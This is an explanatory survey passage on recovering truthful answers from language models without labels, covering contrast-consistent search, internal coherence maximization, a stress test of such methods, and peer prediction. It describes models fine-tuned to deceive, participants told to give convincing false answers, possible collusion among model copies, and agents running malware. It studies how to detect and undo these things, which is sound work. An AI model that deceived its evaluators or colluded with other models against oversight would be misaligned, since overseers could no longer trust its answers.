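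Some people expect that reinforcement learning on a broader set of checkable tasks will carry over to tasks without clear answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that models' skill at writing is weak evidence for this, because people can judge writing reliably even without an answer key, so developers can train on it directly.

### Looking for truth inside the model

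In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to infer what is true from a model's internal activations, without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model the question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its activations each time. They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Without this step, a probe could simply detect which word came last. The probe then turned each set of activations into a probability that the answer was true, and training minimised this loss:

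$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big)^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

Here $x_i^+$ is question $i$ with "Yes", $x_i^-$ is the same question with "No", and $p$ is the probe's output. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 50%.

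| Probability for "Yes" | Probability for "No" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The first and last rows have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that gets every answer right from one that gets every answer backwards. Burns and colleagues used truth labels to choose the orientation, reporting whichever was more accurate on the test questions, although they also described a way to choose without labels. Only a few labels are needed. If a probe is right 71% of the time, 25 questions with known answers would identify the correct orientation about 99% of the time, provided they resembled the rest of the questions.

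Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own preferred answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so this was not a clean test of a model that knows the truth and says something else.

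Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking a property other than truth. Any property that divides the questions in two will do, such as whether a question mentions an animal. The probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so its loss is zero.

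The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took prompts that asked a model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Unsupervised probes did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice about the review, and the probes learned her opinion.

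The consistency condition may not be what made CCS work. Burns and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy without it, by using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the "Yes" and "No" activations differed most. This works when truth is the most prominent difference between the two, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that it can fail otherwise.

### Labels that predict one another

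Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger condition. Jiaxin Wen had also led the disputed experiment on RLHF and misled evaluators. In the new method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), a pretrained model labels a whole set of examples, and a search looks for the labels that best predict one another without contradiction. Developers can then fine-tune the model on those labels. The search tries to maximise

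$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

$D$ is the set of examples $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. The sum measures how probable each label is under the model, given all the other labeled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true", and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count. The second term matters because giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict.

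If either of the claims "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is labeled "true", the model assigns a higher probability to "true" for the other. Labeling both "false" would also be logically consistent, but it would fit the model's understanding of "harmless" less well. The wording of the task therefore helps determine whether the labels are the right way round or reversed, which the CCS loss cannot do.

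Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM starts by labeling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes keeps it if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. It can also revisit earlier labels, which limits the effect of a bad start.

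Wen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on labels from different sources, and also ran CCS on three of the tasks:

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
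| Identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% | – |

*In the third row, the reference labels came from one person per example, and the test answers from a majority of four people. The other reference labels are true labels.*

ICM scored within about a point of true labels on the three tasks that had them, and beat labels from individual people on the fourth. On the blog posts, where people were right only 60% of the time, ICM brought out an ability that human labels would have hidden. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiment with a file that contained no labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

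TruthfulQA seems like a hard case for this method because its questions invite popular falsehoods. The 90.9% score shows that a coherent set of labels can follow the truth rather than those falsehoods. However, Turner showed that the wrong options in the original multiple-choice questions often resemble one another, and labels could become mutually predictable partly by following such patterns. The questions had also been public for years when Meta trained these models. Either factor could also have helped the model trained on true labels, so both cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the small gap between the two models.

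Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM should fail. In each pair of poems, only one contained the word "sun", and they defined that one as better. They instructed the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

A superstitious person's beliefs are also coherent. If the labels say that broken mirrors bring bad luck and that wishes come true, a model can predict that the same person fears black cats. ICM avoids choosing superstitious labels only if the true set of labels is more predictable to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this dependence on the model explicit in its theory of ICM, debate and related methods. It defines coherence as the probability of a model's whole set of answers under the pretrained model, and proves that making answers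 more coherent improves them when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that produces the right answers.

In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM and the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of answers. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. But the scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they don't measure how often the assistant was right.

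### A stress test with fewer convenient conditions

Canavan and colleagues argued in February 2026 that such benchmarks make the methods look better than they are. In the usual datasets, truth is the most prominent feature, about half of the examples are true, and every example has a definite answer. They built datasets that lacked each of these conditions and tested pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

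| Method | Truth labels used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | The model labels examples, then relabels them repeatedly with its earlier labels in the prompt |
| CCS | None | A probe minimises the CCS loss |
| PCA | None | A probe uses the direction along which paired activations differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | A probe learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger |
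| Combined probe | Easy questions | A probe learns from the easy labels and the CCS loss on the hard questions together |
| Ensembles | None or easy questions | Up to 256 probes vote, with weights based on agreement or on accuracy on easy questions |

The first four methods already existed in some form, and the researchers developed the last two to try to improve on them. They used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because, in an earlier comparison, it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

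To test whether the methods would pick up other features instead of truth, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, added a feature to one of the two at random, and asked which solution was better. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with one solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2.

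Another test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method mostly identified leaning. When it asked about accuracy, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

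An 8-billion-parameter model may not encode whether a politician's statement was accurate, in which case no method could have extracted the answer. That would explain a low score for accuracy, but not the tendency to report political leaning instead. Canavan and colleagues also used the methods' failures to infer which features were more salient. A developer without labels could not identify those failures, and so could not use salience to predict when to distrust a method.

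Real data is also often unbalanced. A company looking for malicious code, for example, will have far more harmless code than malicious code. This should cause problems for CCS and PCA at the normalising step. If every claim in the training data is false, then "false" is always the right answer, and subtracting the average for each word should remove the difference between right and wrong answers that the probe needs to find.

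On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct solutions than when trained on balanced data. Training them only on incorrect solutions worked as well as using balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

They also used sequences of ten computer commands by an AI agent, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which was trained on comparisons of numbers instead. It reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The data also contained an accidental clue to which sequences were safe, since 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones included commands from a weaker model.

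The last set of tests mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give clear scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured this as relative confidence:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

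$G$ and $P$ are the scores for mathematics and politics, Var is their variance and $\mu$ is their average. Relative confidence approaches 1 when the political scores cluster around the average mathematics score, and equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more. If the two averages are equal, a value below 60% means that the variance of the political scores was more than two-thirds that of the mathematics scores. In some cases the method had learned to tell mathematics from politics, so the averages were far apart, which also lowers relative confidence.

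No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining methods sometimes helped, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but only partly.

The study did not include methods that fine-tune the model, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing school mathematics with political opinions is unrealistic. Its models are also much weaker than current ones, which could matter because on TruthfulQA ICM did worse than true labels with an 8-billion-parameter model but matched them with a 70-billion-parameter one. Stronger models might represent truth more prominently, but they probably also represent more clearly what professors, voters and users believe, and the study cannot show which effect would be larger.

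### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how rules can reward honesty. Researchers developed it to get crowds to report honestly when nobody can check their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to evaluate and train language models.

In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's centre follows a circle of radius 4, but the obvious answer is 3. The puzzle appeared in an American college admission test in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that many others will say 3, but someone who believes it is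 3 is unlikely to expect anyone to say 4. Qiu and colleagues therefore look for the better-informed participant by testing whose answers are more useful for predicting everyone else's.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates how probable each participant's answer is, with and without seeing another participant's. The score for participant $s$ is

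$$S_s=\sum_{t\neq s}\sum_{j}\Big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\Big]$$

where $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the answers of participants $s$ and $t$, and $P_j$ is the probability that expert $j$ assigns. If reading the first answer raises the expert's probability for the second from 10% to 30%, the first participant gains ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the participant loses about 0.7.

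Qiu and colleagues extended a known theorem to any number of participants. The extended theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are likely to be related, and that the experts receive a separate reward for accurate probabilities. Under these assumptions, if everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by altering its answer, because the expected loss from doing so is a KL divergence, which is never negative. No other stable arrangement gives a higher reward than universal honesty.

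However, the participants could earn the same reward if they all swapped "true" and "false" and the experts learned to interpret the words that way, because the answers would predict one another just as well. CCS has the same ambiguity. The theorem also concerns honesty, not truthfulness.

Models trained on different data will not have the same prior beliefs, so a second theorem drops that assumption. It requires a large and diverse group instead, with limits on how far beliefs can differ. To make the possible gain from dishonesty smaller than $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough for the number of participants $n$ and the number of experts $m$ to satisfy

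$$\min(m,n)\;\ge\;\frac{16\,C}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{C}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\Big)$$

$C$ is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly one participant's answer can indicate another's and one on how far two agents' beliefs can differ. $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With $C=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of about 1,000 characters, the formula requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

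The training experiment used four participants, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and one expert, SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. One participant had instructions to give convincing false answers. The researchers collected about 37,000 questions in subjects from mathematics to law and set the correct answers aside. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which produced 120,000 comparisons for DPO.

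They then took a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful, and trained it on these comparisons. The model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Training on comparisons from a model that judged the answers directly worked less well, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a weak model can help undo deception without knowing the answers. The same training had little effect on Llama models that had not been trained to deceive, and the results don't show that peer prediction can teach a model more than it knew before.

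### Shared errors and collusion

The rolling circle also shows how peer prediction can reward a popular mistake. Suppose the expert does not know that it is a trick question. It gives another participant's answer a 60% chance of being 3 and a 40% chance of being 4. After reading a 3, it raises the first figure to 80%, and after reading a 4, it lowers it to 40%. A participant that has worked out the correct answer, and is 90% sure that the others will fall for the trick, can then expect these rewards:

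| Answer given | If the other says 3 (90%) | If the other says 4 (10%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, which is correct | −0.41 | 0.41 | −0.32 |
| 3, the popular mistake | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0.19 |

*The probabilities are invented for illustration.*

The participant does better by giving the wrong answer. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the expert to know as much as the participant about how others tend to answer. But a strong model will often know more than a weak expert about which mistakes are common. The problem is worse if all the participants believe the answer is 3, because they all answer honestly and nothing in their answers indicates that it is 4.

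Qiu and colleagues identify a related gap in their slides. A participant earns nothing by reporting what it knows if that knowledge has no bearing on anyone else's answer. A model that alone had found a flaw in an accepted proof could be in that position. They suggest making the group large and varied, so that no participant can be sure it is the only one that knows something, but say they are not satisfied with this remedy.

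The method's performance varied by subject in a way that fits these concerns. The researchers compared models' average scores with their accuracy in many subjects. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in scientific and technical subjects, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorem's assumptions.

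They also found that weaker experts were better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. A strong expert can often work out the answer alone, they argue, but a weak one relies on what the participants say and therefore suffers more from a misleading answer. Results for individual answers show a similar pattern:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct judging |
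|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because a single answer can only be right or wrong. The change of sign matters more, because it means that with the largest expert, peer prediction tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. Training on those scores could have made a model less truthful. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers. This again requires a small number of truth labels, and it assumes that what works on those tasks will work on harder ones.

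In the training experiment, three participants were honest and one was deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones when two or more of the four were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The researchers also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families, to check that the scores did not simply reward resemblance. Weaker experts again did better.

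None of these experiments tested real collusion, because the deceptive participants followed similar instructions but did not coordinate their answers. The theorems cover only a participant that changes its own strategy while the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against coordinated deception to future research. Copies of one model might arrive at the same false answer without communicating.

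### Checking the result without an answer key

All these studies kept truth labels out of some or all of the training and then used them to measure success. There was no other way to find out whether the methods worked, so the "hard" questions had to be ones that people had already answered. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, for which people can't yet produce reliable labels no matter how hard they try.

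A developer facing such questions would not have the final score. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method were tracking something other than lawbreaking, no one would discover the mistake until it caused serious harm.

The developer could test the method on easier questions with known answers. This would reveal a probe with its labels reversed or a badly chosen expert, but not a misleading feature that appears only in the hard questions. The developer could also run several methods and trust the answers they agree on. On the LIAR statements, however, nearly all of Canavan and colleagues' methods followed political leaning more closely than accuracy, so their agreement would have wrongly reassured the developer.
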